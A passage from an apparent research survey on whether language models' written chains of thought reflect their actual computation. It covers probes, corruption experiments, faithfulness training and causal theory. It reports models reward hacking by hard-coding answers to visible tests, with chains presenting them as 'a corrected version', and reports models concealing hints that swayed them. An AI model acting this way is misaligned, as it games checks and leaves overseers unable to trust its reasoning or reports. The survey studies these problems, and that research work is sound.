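The researchers compared how fast the probe and the reader of the text gained accuracy as the chain went on. The average difference between the two rates, where 0 means that both improved equally fast, was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so a task that makes one model work out its answer in the text may not do the same for another.

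In one history question, the probe gave more than 90% confidence to an answer before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, with no change in the probe's confidence. In a question about Python, the probe's confidence in the wrong option had risen to 90% when the model wrote about a difference between two versions of the language. Both the written answer and the probe's prediction then changed to a different option. Reasoning chains in which the probe stayed confident throughout had fewer than half as many moments of doubt or backtracking per step as other chains.

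Stopping the model early shows that it can reach the answer without the rest of the chain, but not whether the rest of the chain has any influence when the model writes it. A model could reach an answer directly at the start and then write reasoning that would also have been enough to produce it.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) goes further by damaging the chain. In a smaller GPT-OSS model with 20 billion parameters, it locates the point where the text so far already leads to the final answer. At a corruption level of 20%, the answer survived in 61% of runs when the damage came before this point and in 95% when it came after. The later steps often looked like careful rechecking, but damaging them rarely changed the answer, which is good evidence that the model didn't need them. However, the model could still read the intact earlier steps, so the later ones might have been sufficient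 by themselves.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) adds evidence that such empty steps occur mainly in easier tasks. The paper compares cutting chains off at steps that a detector had flagged as empty with cutting them off at neighbouring steps. The flagged steps were emptier than their neighbours on several benchmarks with simple answers, but not on competition mathematics or GPQA-Diamond.

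A probe that can read the answer only late in a chain may just be detecting the word the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), for example, a probe was at chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote its final answer in the conclusion, and reached 0.857 one token before. Detecting the upcoming word can't easily explain the MMLU results, where the answer was readable from the first step and forced answers agreed with the probe.

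The position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) concludes from evidence of this kind that hidden states often carry "a decisive part of the computation" before the text reveals it. To show that this part is decisive, researchers would have to do more than read the answer from the hidden state. They would have to change the hidden state, leave the text alone and see whether the answer changed accordingly.

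### Dependence rises with difficulty

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how dependence on the chain varies with difficulty. They started from questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its chain, removed everything after that step and made the model continue. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, which they attribute to the model following the error:

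| Model | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The datasets also differ in the kind of error that Jia and Mu inserted, so they compared the effects of changing a number. This led Gemma to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on grade-school maths but 64.5% of the time on hard multi-step arithmetic. The kind of error still mattered, since sentences that asserted a wrong conclusion misled Gemma on only 18.6% of the hard arithmetic problems.

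Some of the figures for BIG-Bench Hard are too high because the scoring missed correct answers written in a different form. In a random sample, human annotators found that 24% of continuations followed the error, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The three datasets stayed in the same order, with 15% for the exam questions and 0% for grade-school maths.

Jia and Mu consider the spread within MMLU their cleanest evidence, because every subject has the same format. The rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts". But global facts largely tests recall, so a model that follows a false statement there probably does so because it cannot reliably recall the fact, not because it needs the text for a long calculation. Difficulty may thus increase dependence both by making the model need the written computation and by making it more likely to follow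 what the text states.

The DeepSeek model, which learned from the output of a reasoning model, often pointed out the planted mistake and fixed it. It had to read the mistake to do this, so its low rates don't mean that it ignored its chain of thought.

How much a model depends on its written reasoning varies with the model's ability as well as the task. Lanham and colleagues found that on seven of eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing out its reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, where they could control the difficulty, models depended less on written reasoning as they got larger and as the sums got shorter.

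Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, seem at first to contradict Jia and Mu. They also corrupted a step and cut off the rest, and they also tested Gemma-2-9B on grade-school maths. They then measured how far the right answer led its best competitor, in scaled logits:

drop = (lead with clean chain − lead with corrupted chain) ÷ |lead with clean chain| × 100

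Gemma lost 61.5% of its lead on the same dataset where it had followed the error only 3.9% of the time. The results probably differ because Jia and Mu let the model keep writing, so it could redo the calculation, while Ye and colleagues measured its answer right after the cut. The lead can also shrink without changing the answer.

Ye and colleagues report that a step's influence peaks about 70% to 85% of the way through the chain and then falls. They acknowledge that a small drop can mean either that the model doesn't use a step or that the earlier steps were already enough.

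On a logic task, corrupting a step increased Gemma's lead by 52.5%, and the researchers conclude that the chain distracted the model from an answer it already had. Some of this increase may have a simpler explanation. One corruption changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". Where the right answer is "False", the added negative could make that word more likely whether or not the model had already settled on it.

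### Parallel pathways inside a single written step

Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, looked inside Llama-2 7B while it wrote a chain of thought. They used puzzles about invented creatures so the model couldn't rely on remembered facts. In one puzzle, the model had to decide whether Max is bright, given that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus. It wrote "Max is a lempus. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a tumpus" and so on.

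By the time the model has to write the last "tumpus", the word is in both the question and the chain of thought. Dutta and colleagues converted each attention head's output into the word it promoted most, then traced the heads that promoted the right word back to the text they drew on. Several heads promoted it at once, all in the second half of the network. Some of the pathways started in the question, others in the chain of thought, and a few in the worked examples before the question, where the same invented word had played a different role.

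The mix of direct and mediated routes changed from step to step. Early steps drew on the question, because the words they needed weren't in the chain yet. Steps that combined two statements into a new one also drew on the chain. Both routes can therefore contribute to the same written word, and it would be misleading to say that the model as a whole either uses its chain or ignores it.

This evidence shows where the information came from, but not whether any one source would have been enough. To make the tracing manageable, the researchers also switched off between 475 and 663 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, depending on the step, which left accuracy at roughly 90% of its original level. The remaining heads may have compensated for the missing ones, so the balance between sources may be different in the intact model. The researchers didn't study the MLP layers.

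### Correct chains that the answer doesn't depend on

A chain can be correct from start to finish and still have no influence on the answer. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, built a case simple enough to separate the two properties. They trained a transformer with three layers on chains such as:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around after 96 and −1 becomes 96. The model can get 96 from the written step, 18 − 19, or directly from the prompt. Both methods produce the same chain, so a reader can't tell which one the model used. But if a researcher changes the written 18 to 30, a model that relies on the step will answer 11, and a model that skips it will still answer 96.

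When the training data contained no errors, the model learned to rely on the written step, although either method would have fitted the data perfectly. The researchers suggest that training favours the simpler rule, since 18 − 19 needs one operation and evaluating the prompt directly needs two. Consistent with this, when they made the prompt harder to evaluate, it took more errors in the written steps before the model began to skip them.

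When 1% of prompts and 10% of written steps contained errors, the model's method changed during training. At first it relied on the written step, and by the end it skipped it. In between, it compared the step with the prompt and guessed almost evenly among all 97 numbers if they disagreed. Changing either one during this middle phase destroys the answer, which makes both look necessary even though each contains everything needed for the answer. Contradicting a step is therefore a different test from removing it.

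### Does the Hydra effect explain why deleted steps often don't matter?

The Hydra effect may not explain why answers often survive the loss of a written step, because the evidence for it comes from a different kind of intervention. McGrath and colleagues disabled a layer during a single forward pass, which is one run of the network to predict one token, and the layers above it responded within that run. Deleting a sentence leaves every component working normally on a different text, often over hundreds of further passes, and each pass can use the text written in earlier ones.

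An answer can survive the deletion of a sentence from the written reasoning because the model never used the sentence, because other sentences contain the same information, because the model writes the sentence again, or because it works out the missing result internally. Only the last case resembles the Hydra effect, and only if the internal computation increases in response to the deletion. If the computation was just as strong before the deletion, the answer was overdetermined and no self-repair took place.

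Gemma's results on grade-school maths suggest that rewriting is often the better explanation. The model nearly always recovered when it could keep writing, but lost much of its lead when it had to answer immediately. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different edits and measures.

Researchers could use the triangle problem to test directly whether deleting a written step and ablating the heads that read it trigger the same mechanism. They would replace the written 13 with filler of the same length, to keep the remaining words in position, and require an answer in the next token, so that the model couldn't write the number again. They would then measure whether heads that read the question contributed more than before. If so, freezing those heads at their original values should make the model fail. Finally, they would restore the 13 and switch off the heads that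 read it. If the same components took over again, the mechanism would be the same. Neither Dutta and colleagues nor McGrath and colleagues made this comparison.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports that removing a particular set of internal features affected answers by similar amounts whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning first, so the written and direct routes seem to share components. This doesn't show that one route takes over when the other fails. If anything, shared components would make the routes worse backups for each other, since a single fault could damage both.

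### Are written steps necessary on hard tasks?

Boppana and colleagues conclude from the GPQA-Diamond results that models need a chain for harder questions. One theoretical reason to expect this is a proof, cited in *Opening the Black Box*, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve certain problems that require more sequential steps as the input grows, such as finding whether two points in a network are connected. Each written token gives the model another pass through its layers, so a chain lets it perform more of these steps. The survey also cites an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which chains helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic.

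The proof doesn't establish which questions are too long for a given model to answer without written reasoning, and that limit differs between models. GPT-6 Astra can combine more facts without writing than earlier models could, so written reasoning that an older model needed may be optional for a newer one.

Experiments that insert errors can't show that a chain is necessary either. When a wrong number in the chain leads Gemma to a wrong answer, the chain has overridden whatever the direct route would have produced, but Gemma might have answered correctly with no chain. Comparing accuracy with and without a chain gives better evidence. On the algebra problems, Lanham and colleagues' model scored 43% with a chain and 28% without, where guessing among the five options would score 20%, so it could do little algebra without writing. On the MMLU questions, it scored 68% without a chain, so it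 needed one for few of its right answers.

Models may not need their whole chain of thought, even on hard tasks. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond as soon as a probe's confidence reached 80%, the model kept 97% of its accuracy with half the tokens.

The reply is right that a model needs some of its written steps, at least for tasks near the limit of its ability. But written reasoning that includes a necessary step can still omit other parts of the computation. For example, a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs 5 and 12 may need to write down the hypotenuse, 13, because it can't find it internally. It may then add the three sides using an estimate and a last-digit calculation that it doesn't write down.

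## Training models to depend on their written reasoning

Most researchers try to work out, after a model has answered, how much of the answer came through the written reasoning and how much came directly from the prompt. Some instead train the model to rely less on the direct route. If a model could find the triangle's perimeter only by using the 13 it had written, a reader could judge the written reasoning by checking whether it leads to 30.

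### Changing what the model learns from

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, require three things of a chain C, given a prompt P and an answer A:

sufficiency: H(A | C) is low

completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

necessity: changing C changes A

H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer A that remains after reading the chain C. I(P; A | C) is how much the prompt P would further reduce that uncertainty. If a hint in the prompt changed the answer and the chain never mentions the hint, the chain is incomplete. If the answer was already determined before the model wrote the chain, the chain may be sufficient and complete but unnecessary.

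The researchers measure sufficiency by having a separate language model predict the answer from the chain. For the other two properties, they block the answer's attention to the prompt or to the chain and measure how much the answer's probabilities change. Because they block only one at a time, a chain would look complete but unnecessary if the chain and the prompt were each enough to produce the answer.

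Blocking the chain also failed a check. On science questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its chains and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, but this measure ranked DeepSeek's chains as the more necessary. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on gradients, which measure how much the answer responds to a tiny change in each token's vector:

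chain share = sensitivity to chain tokens ÷ sensitivity to all tokens

The gradient measures ranked the two models correctly, but any measure had a 50% chance of doing so by luck. These measures can attribute an output partly to each of two active causes, but they would miss an inactive backup pathway, because a tiny change to it has no effect.

The training never rewards these measures. The model writes several responses to each prompt, each response is scored only on its answer, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. The researchers compared four versions, which differ in how the model learns from these scores. One blocks the answer's attention to the prompt while computing the update. Another leaves that attention in place but stops the model from learning through it. A third, CoT Gradient, lets only the chain's tokens contribute directly to changes in the weights.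 The last, FACT, disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt to make the task harder, so that the model learns to cope with an unreliable prompt.

| Task and model | Available shortcut | Task performance | What the chains revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Gemma 3 1B | Copy "a Stanford professor's" guess, right 75% of the time | Most versions levelled off near 75%, as did ordinary training | All four versions mentioned the guess more often |
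| Code repair, Gemma 3 4B | Hard-code the answers to the visible tests | Nearly all visible tests passed, but only about 32% of hidden ones | All but the version that blocks learning through attention showed the hard-coded answers more often |
| Maths problems, Qwen2.5 7B | Follow a wrong hint, added only after training | CoT Gradient matched ordinary training on problems without hints | With CoT Gradient, about 90% of the chains that followed a hint reflected it |

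The shortcuts mostly remained. Every version learned to hard-code answers, and on the maths problems, models trained with CoT Gradient followed wrong hints about as often as those given ordinary training. The main exception was arithmetic, where models trained with CoT Gradient were considerably more accurate when the professor's guess was wrong.

### Did the direct route disappear?

The measures of what chains reveal are fairly lenient. In arithmetic, a chain counts as mentioning the guess if it contains the guessed number. In one code example, a monitor could spot the hard-coded answers in the chain, but the text before them describes ordinary bugs and introduces the answers as "a corrected version".

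A model could also meet all three requirements by working out the answer internally, writing it in the chain and copying it from there. The final answer would then depend on the chain, but the model would do as much hidden computation as before, now to produce the chain instead of the final answer.

Jia and colleagues come closest to a decisive test when they change the professor's guess in either the prompt or the chain and compare how far the answer's probabilities shift:

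score = (chain shift − prompt shift) ÷ (chain shift + prompt shift)

Ordinary training pushed this score further and further below zero, so the prompt mattered more and more. Three of the new versions stayed near or above zero, and FACT improved less consistently. This is good evidence that the models use the written number rather than merely mention it. But a score of zero means both routes matter equally, and the score can rise without the direct route getting weaker. For example, if both shifts are 0.1, the score is 0, but if the chain shift grows to 0.3 while the prompt shift stays at 0.1, the score rises to 0.5.

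A better test would replace the guess and everything derived from it in the chain with filler, leave the guess in the prompt and make the model answer immediately. If training had removed the direct route, the guess should no longer influence the answer. The researchers' chain-blocking measure is similar, but it records how far the probabilities move, not whether the guess is still the most probable answer. There is reason to expect some of the direct route to survive, because all four changes apply only during training updates, and in normal use the answer can still attend to the prompt.

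### Rewarding chains that predict behaviour

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward the model's chain of thought itself. They add a cue, such as the user's opinion, to a question. A second language model, the simulator, reads the question, chain and answer, and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. The chain counts as faithful if the prediction is right.

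In one example, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and adds that they think the answer is no. GPT-OSS 120B answered "no" both before and after training. Before training, its chain of thought mentioned the user's view but gave moral reasons for "no". After training, the model argued for "yes" in its chain of thought, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's perspective. The simulator could now predict that the model would answer "yes" if the user hadn't given an opinion.

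When a chain fails this test, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it to admit the cue's influence, making up to ten attempts. Training makes the successful rewrite more likely and the failed chain less likely. Chains get extra weight if adding them to the answer changes whether the simulator's prediction is right.

The method worked well for cues. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator caught 87% of the answers that a cue had changed, up from 12%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. Task accuracy usually changed by no more than 1 or 2 percentage points.

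The gains were much smaller when the second question differed in less predictable ways, such as by asking about a different mixture. The simulator's accuracy then rose by about 2 points, and on two of four datasets the gain came from more predictable answers rather than better chains. Training also did little for cues that argued against an option, such as a planted comment marking it incorrect. Hase and Potts combine the rates of correct alarms and correct non-alarms into one score. For Qwen3-235B, this score rose from 34% to 72% with cues in favour of an option but only from 53% to 57% with cues against one. The models seem to have learned to report certain familiar influences rather than to describe their own reasoning in general.

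Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish training a model's description to match its behaviour from training its behaviour to match its description. Counterfactual simulation training aims to change the description. Hase and Potts don't try to stop cues from influencing the model, and they chose the extra weight partly to keep that influence steady. With a lower weight, the simulator's accuracy could rise while the cues' influence fell, so a better score may reflect a change in behaviour as well as in description.

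The reward also favours leaving out some real causes. Suppose the user's opinion and the model's judgement both support "no", and either would be enough to produce that answer. Removing the opinion doesn't change the answer, so a chain that cites the opinion as a cause could lead the simulator to predict a change that doesn't happen. Training would then teach the model not to mention the opinion, even though it was a sufficient cause.

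The doughnut example leaves open what produces the answer after training. The opinion may still act directly, with the admission as an accurate report. Or the admission, which comes before the answer, may now be what makes the model say "no". Researchers could find out by removing the opinion from the prompt, the admission and its conclusion from the chain, or both, and forcing an immediate answer:

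| What produces "no" | Nothing removed | Admission removed | Opinion removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the opinion, acting directly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only the admission | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Either is enough | No | No | No | Yes |
| Both are needed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hase and Potts measure the simulator's predictions, which can't separate these cases, since the simulator would be right in all four.

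### Fewer connections, smaller circuits

Another approach is to limit the number of connections in the network. This should discourage parallel pathways, because a duplicate pathway needs connections of its own. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models.

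The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still worked when they held the rest of the model at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string.

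A small circuit could still have a duplicate elsewhere in the model. Gao and colleagues therefore also removed the circuits and left the rest of each model intact. Performance fell severely, so any backup evidently couldn't do the whole job. By contrast, GPT-2 small still ranked "Mary" first on 71% of prompts after losing both its name movers and its documented backups. Gao and colleagues' removal test provides better evidence that alternative pathways are weak or absent than either form of chain-of-thought training does.

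Some redundancy remained, though. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, attention layer 2 computes the depth of nesting, and layer 3 writes nearly the same signal to the same place. The researchers deleted layer 3's contribution and scaled up layer 2's to compensate, mostly to simplify the description, so the published diagram is simpler than the trained model. Setting layer 3's signal to zero raised the model's average prediction loss by 0.004, but replacing it with a rescaled version of layer 2's signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. Layer 3 therefore contributed, but added little information of its own.

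Researchers could test whether sparsity reduces the number of pathways as well as their size by removing a circuit, searching the damaged model for another that does the same task, and repeating this in an ordinary model of equal ability. Gao and colleagues removed circuits, but they mainly compared their models with ordinary ones on circuit size.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect them to reach the frontier. The follow-up paper *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the remaining weights have a recognisable role, far more than in ordinary models. But the tasks studied involve predicting a token or two of code, with no written reasoning, so the results don't show whether a sparse model's chain of thought would be more faithful.

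### Moving the reasoning into loops

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, strengthen the hidden computation instead of weakening it. Their Ouro models run the same stack of layers four times for each token. The versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. After each loop, the model can convert its hidden state into a provisional answer, which the researchers call a faithful snapshot of its reasoning.

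A transformer's answer always depends on its hidden states in one sense, since they produce it. Zhu and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which changing an intermediate state should change the final answer. They write that they can't manipulate the latent process, so they checked whether the answer changed from loop to loop. The model judged whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs from Quora meant the same thing. Its answers after the second loop matched those after the third 55.1% of the time and those after the fourth 36.1% of the time.

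They take this as a sign that the later loops do real computation, which seems right, but that computation may not be better reasoning. With only two possible answers, random guessing would give 50% agreement, so 36.1% suggests a general shift from one answer to the other. If the second loop answered "same" for a random 80% of pairs and the fourth for a random 20%, they would agree 32% of the time, even though neither loop's answers depended on the questions.

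*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer changes of answer in ordinary generation. In six of the eight looped models tested, including all four versions of Ouro, the top choice after the first loop was also the final one for 76% to 89% of answer tokens. The two studies are compatible, because most tokens in a written answer are easier to predict than a verdict on an ambiguous pair. Harder maths problems didn't cause noticeably more changes, although one might expect them to if the loops were doing the difficult reasoning.

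Olszowiec and colleagues also show that looped models can draw on information outside their latent states. Some looped models, unlike Ouro, receive the prompt again at every loop. These models tolerated noise 50 times as large as their starting state, presumably because they could use the prompt to rebuild what they had lost. Noise four times as large as the starting state made Ouro produce broken or unrelated text. However, Ouro's starting state is the prompt itself, so the noise damaged the question and not an intermediate thought.

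Replacing Ouro's whole state after the second loop would have the same problem, because by then only the state contains the question. A more useful test would change one intermediate fact, such as swapping Texas for California in the Dallas question. If the model then answered "Sacramento", the later loops would be using that fact. If it still answered "Austin", they might have retrieved Texas again or used the direct link from Dallas. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) studies how Ouro's later loops redirect such two-hop retrieval. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that interventions on latent reasoning are also feasible in COCONUT and CODI, two systems that reason in vectors instead of written words. It replaces single latent steps and follows the effects through the later steps.

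Even if Ouro passed such a test, its written reasoning would be no easier to trust. Some versions of Ouro also write a chain of thought, but extra loops let a model compute more without writing it down, so it could rely less on the chain to reach its answer.

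## Why removing one cause can fail to reveal it

Researchers who switch off a component and watch the output rely on an old idea of causation. In 1748 David Hume defined a cause as something without which the effect "had never existed". In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis made this more precise by saying that E depends on C if E would have happened with C and would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, because the harm would not have occurred but for the defendant's act. Mueller points out that the test suits neural networks unusually well. A researcher can rerun a model with one attention head removed, but a doctor can't go back and see how a patient would have done without a medicine.

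Philosophers often use a story about two stone-throwers to show where the test fails.

### Two stones and one bottle

In a case of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle. The stones hit at the same moment, and either one alone would have broken it. Because the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, neither throw counts as a cause under the but-for test.

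Now suppose there is preemption: Suzy's stone arrives first, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle used to be. The test again implies that neither throw was a cause. That is a worse mistake, because almost everyone would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't.

*Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) explains that a description containing only the two throws and the bottle can't distinguish the case where both stones hit from the case where only Suzy's does, because in both cases the bottle breaks if either person throws. The description also has to include whether each stone hits. An experimenter who looks only at the bottle will miss the difference, which lies in the steps between the throws and the break.

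### Which case do networks resemble?

Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. In GPT-2 small, the name movers would then correspond to Suzy and the backup heads to Billy. The comparison is loose because the backup heads already add a little to "Mary" in the intact model. It is looser still if Ahmad and colleagues are right that self-repair only reduces opposition that was already there, because a head that merely stops opposing an answer isn't a second thrower like Billy.

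Overdetermination, in which two active causes are each enough to produce the answer, is harder to find. In 2024 Mueller knew of no strict case in a large language model, but *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls it "ubiquitous" in neural networks. The two may be using the term differently, since the 2025 paper uses "overdetermination" and "redundancy" interchangeably. A network that still works after losing some neurons is redundant in a broad sense, but it does not necessarily contain two such causes.

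*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* comes closer to a demonstration. It tests all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons in three small models. One question leads from *The Lion King* through its main character, Simba, to the answer, Scar. The experiment replaces neurons' values with those from a question that asks only for the main character, which pushes the models towards "Simba". Replacing the values of four neurons could be enough in Qwen3-1.7B, while Gemma-3-1B needed at least seven and Llama-3.2-1B at least eight.

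Across all the questions, replacing the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two smaller groups with no neuron in common could each change it. Since replacing either group was enough to change "Scar" to "Simba", the original answer needed both groups. They were therefore jointly necessary for "Scar" and did not overdetermine it. To demonstrate overdetermination, researchers would have to find two active groups such that the model still answers "Scar" when either group is removed alone, but not when both are removed, and show that neither group changes when the other is removed.

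The same paper cites a language-model circuit in which no single connection is necessary. This is closer to overdetermination, though it doesn't show that any one connection was sufficient.

### Graded effects

One objection is that the stone-thrower example is a poor guide to neural networks, because a bottle either breaks or doesn't, while a network's components usually make contributions that vary in size and add up.

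There is good evidence that a component can contribute to an answer even when removing it doesn't change that answer. In groups of 12 neurons, adding up the effects of single neurons explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted noticeably. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports two combinations of model and task in which removing the main heads reduced the right answer's lead but left that answer in first place. A researcher who recorded only the top answer would have concluded that these heads did nothing.

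Mueller replies that graded effects can still be too small to notice. Suppose a later component's output is the logistic function of its input, which levels off near 1. The input is −3 without A or B, and each of them adds 6. The output is then 0.9999 with both, 0.953 with one and 0.047 with neither. Removing A or B alone lowers the output by less than 0.05, while removing both lowers it by 0.95. Researchers also tend to keep only components whose effect exceeds a cut-off, which turns a graded measurement back into a yes-or-no one. With a cut-off of 0.05, they would discard both A and B.

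The objection is mostly right about the final logits, because components' contributions add together there. It is weaker for components in the middle of a network, whose outputs often pass through functions that level off. A graded measure also doesn't stop other components from compensating for a removed one, which hid most of the name movers' contribution in GPT-2 small.

Mueller argues against accepting a few missed causes in exchange for a faster search, because models may store some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others. Removing one cause at a time would then repeatedly miss the causes of those behaviours, making the resulting picture of the model biased as well as incomplete.

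### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual causation" that handles both of the stone-throwing cases. The simplest version comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. It describes a situation as a set of variables linked by equations. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

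AC1: X = x and the outcome both actually happened.

AC2 is met if changing X to some other value x′, while holding some set W of other variables at their actual values, prevents the outcome.

AC3: no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

AC2 is the but-for test, except that the variables in W can be held fixed. If W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. AC3 keeps out irrelevant details. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

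When Suzy's stone arrives first, Billy's stone doesn't hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. This requires us to imagine that Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and somehow misses. Halpern justifies this by arguing that people who blame Suzy point to the fact that her stone actually hit the bottle and Billy's didn't. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle breaks without it whichever facts we hold fixed.

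When the stones hit together, neither throw passes by itself. Billy's stone did hit, so freezing that fact doesn't save the bottle. But taking away both throws does, so the two throws together are the cause, and each is what Halpern calls "part of a cause". Applied to components A and B, the two tests give these verdicts:

| Arrangement | But-for test | Halpern's 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Joint necessity | A and B are each a cause | A and B are each a cause |
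| Overdetermination | Neither is a cause | A and B together are the cause |
| Preemption | Neither is a cause | A is the cause and B is not |

Under this definition, what counts as a cause still depends on the threshold for the outcome. In one of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60 kg. If it takes 120 kg to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If it takes 80 kg, only the larger polluter is. If it takes 50 kg, the two companies together are a cause, but neither is one on its own. Two attention heads that add 1.0 and 0.6 to a score would be classified in the same three ways as the threshold fell from 1.2 to 0.8 to 0.5, even though neither head had changed.

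Whether an action counts as a cause can also depend on the available alternatives, as Dyrkolbotn (2017) points out in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*. In the paper's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, changing her action alone would have saved Bob, so she is the only cause. If her only alternative was half a dose, Bob would still have received a lethal amount, and he survives only if both women act differently. Jane is then part of the cause, although her action is the same. Researchers make a similar choice when they pick a replacement value for an ablation. Zero ablation is like Julie giving nothing, while mean ablation may leave part of the component's contribution in place, like Julie giving half a dose.

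Applying the definition exactly to a whole network is impractical. To test one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, a researcher might have to consider freezing each of the 2¹⁴³ possible combinations of the other heads. Halpern proved that the problem is NP-complete even for a single component, so nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds every actual cause of an outcome, but demonstrates it on random models with at most 15 variables.

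### Holding a backup still

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an answer is the layer that acted in the intact model or the circuits that compensate when that layer is removed. They suggest using actual causation to decide. Their toy equation for self-repair, y = x + f(x, u), shows how this would work. In the undisturbed run, x copies the input u, which is 3, and the backup f is 0. The outcome in question is that y is at least 3. Setting x to 0 makes f supply the 3 instead, so the outcome still occurs and x fails the but-for test. But if we hold f at 0, its actual value, setting x to 0 lowers y to 0. This makes x = 3 an actual cause of the outcome.

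This is the same operation as freezing later components to measure a direct effect. Removing x has a total effect of 0 and a direct effect of −3. Under the definition, researchers have a reason to prefer the direct effect when they want to know what produced an answer, because the backup was inactive in that run.

A component can be an actual cause of an answer even when its direct effect is zero. Halpern discusses a case in which A switches on both B and C, and either of those is enough to produce D. If we freeze B or C, removing A no longer prevents D, because the frozen one still produces it. If we freeze neither, removing A does prevent D. In a network, A could be an early head that feeds two later ones. Freezing everything downstream would give that early head a direct effect of zero, even though the answer depended on it. The definition of actual causation avoids this mistake because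 it lets us choose what to freeze.

Real cases are also less clear-cut than the toy example. When Gong and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's name movers and froze the documented backups, the model still favoured "Mary". If everything else were frozen too, removing the name movers would subtract their full 2.52 from the original logit difference of 2.57, leaving an average of 0.05, nearly a tie. So the name movers are probably an actual cause of "Mary" beating "John" on some prompts, but may have caused only the size of its lead on others.

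### When a later part cancels a contribution

Erasure is a harder case for the definition. In erasure, f = −x, so the output, x + f, is always 0. But when x is 3, holding f at −3 and setting x to 0 changes the output to −3. The definition therefore counts x = 3 as a cause of the output being 0, even though the output never varies with x in normal operation.

Halpern tells a story with the same structure. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and take away the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. Most people would disagree, because the antidote only protected the victim from poison that would not have been there without it.

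The usual reply is to require that the imagined situation that reveals a cause be at least as normal as what actually happened. A situation in which the assassin poisons the coffee when there is no antidote contradicts the story, so it doesn't count. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) compares this with ordinary preemption, where neither the main cause nor the backup acts in the imagined situation. That situation ranks as more normal than the real one, so the main cause still counts as a cause.

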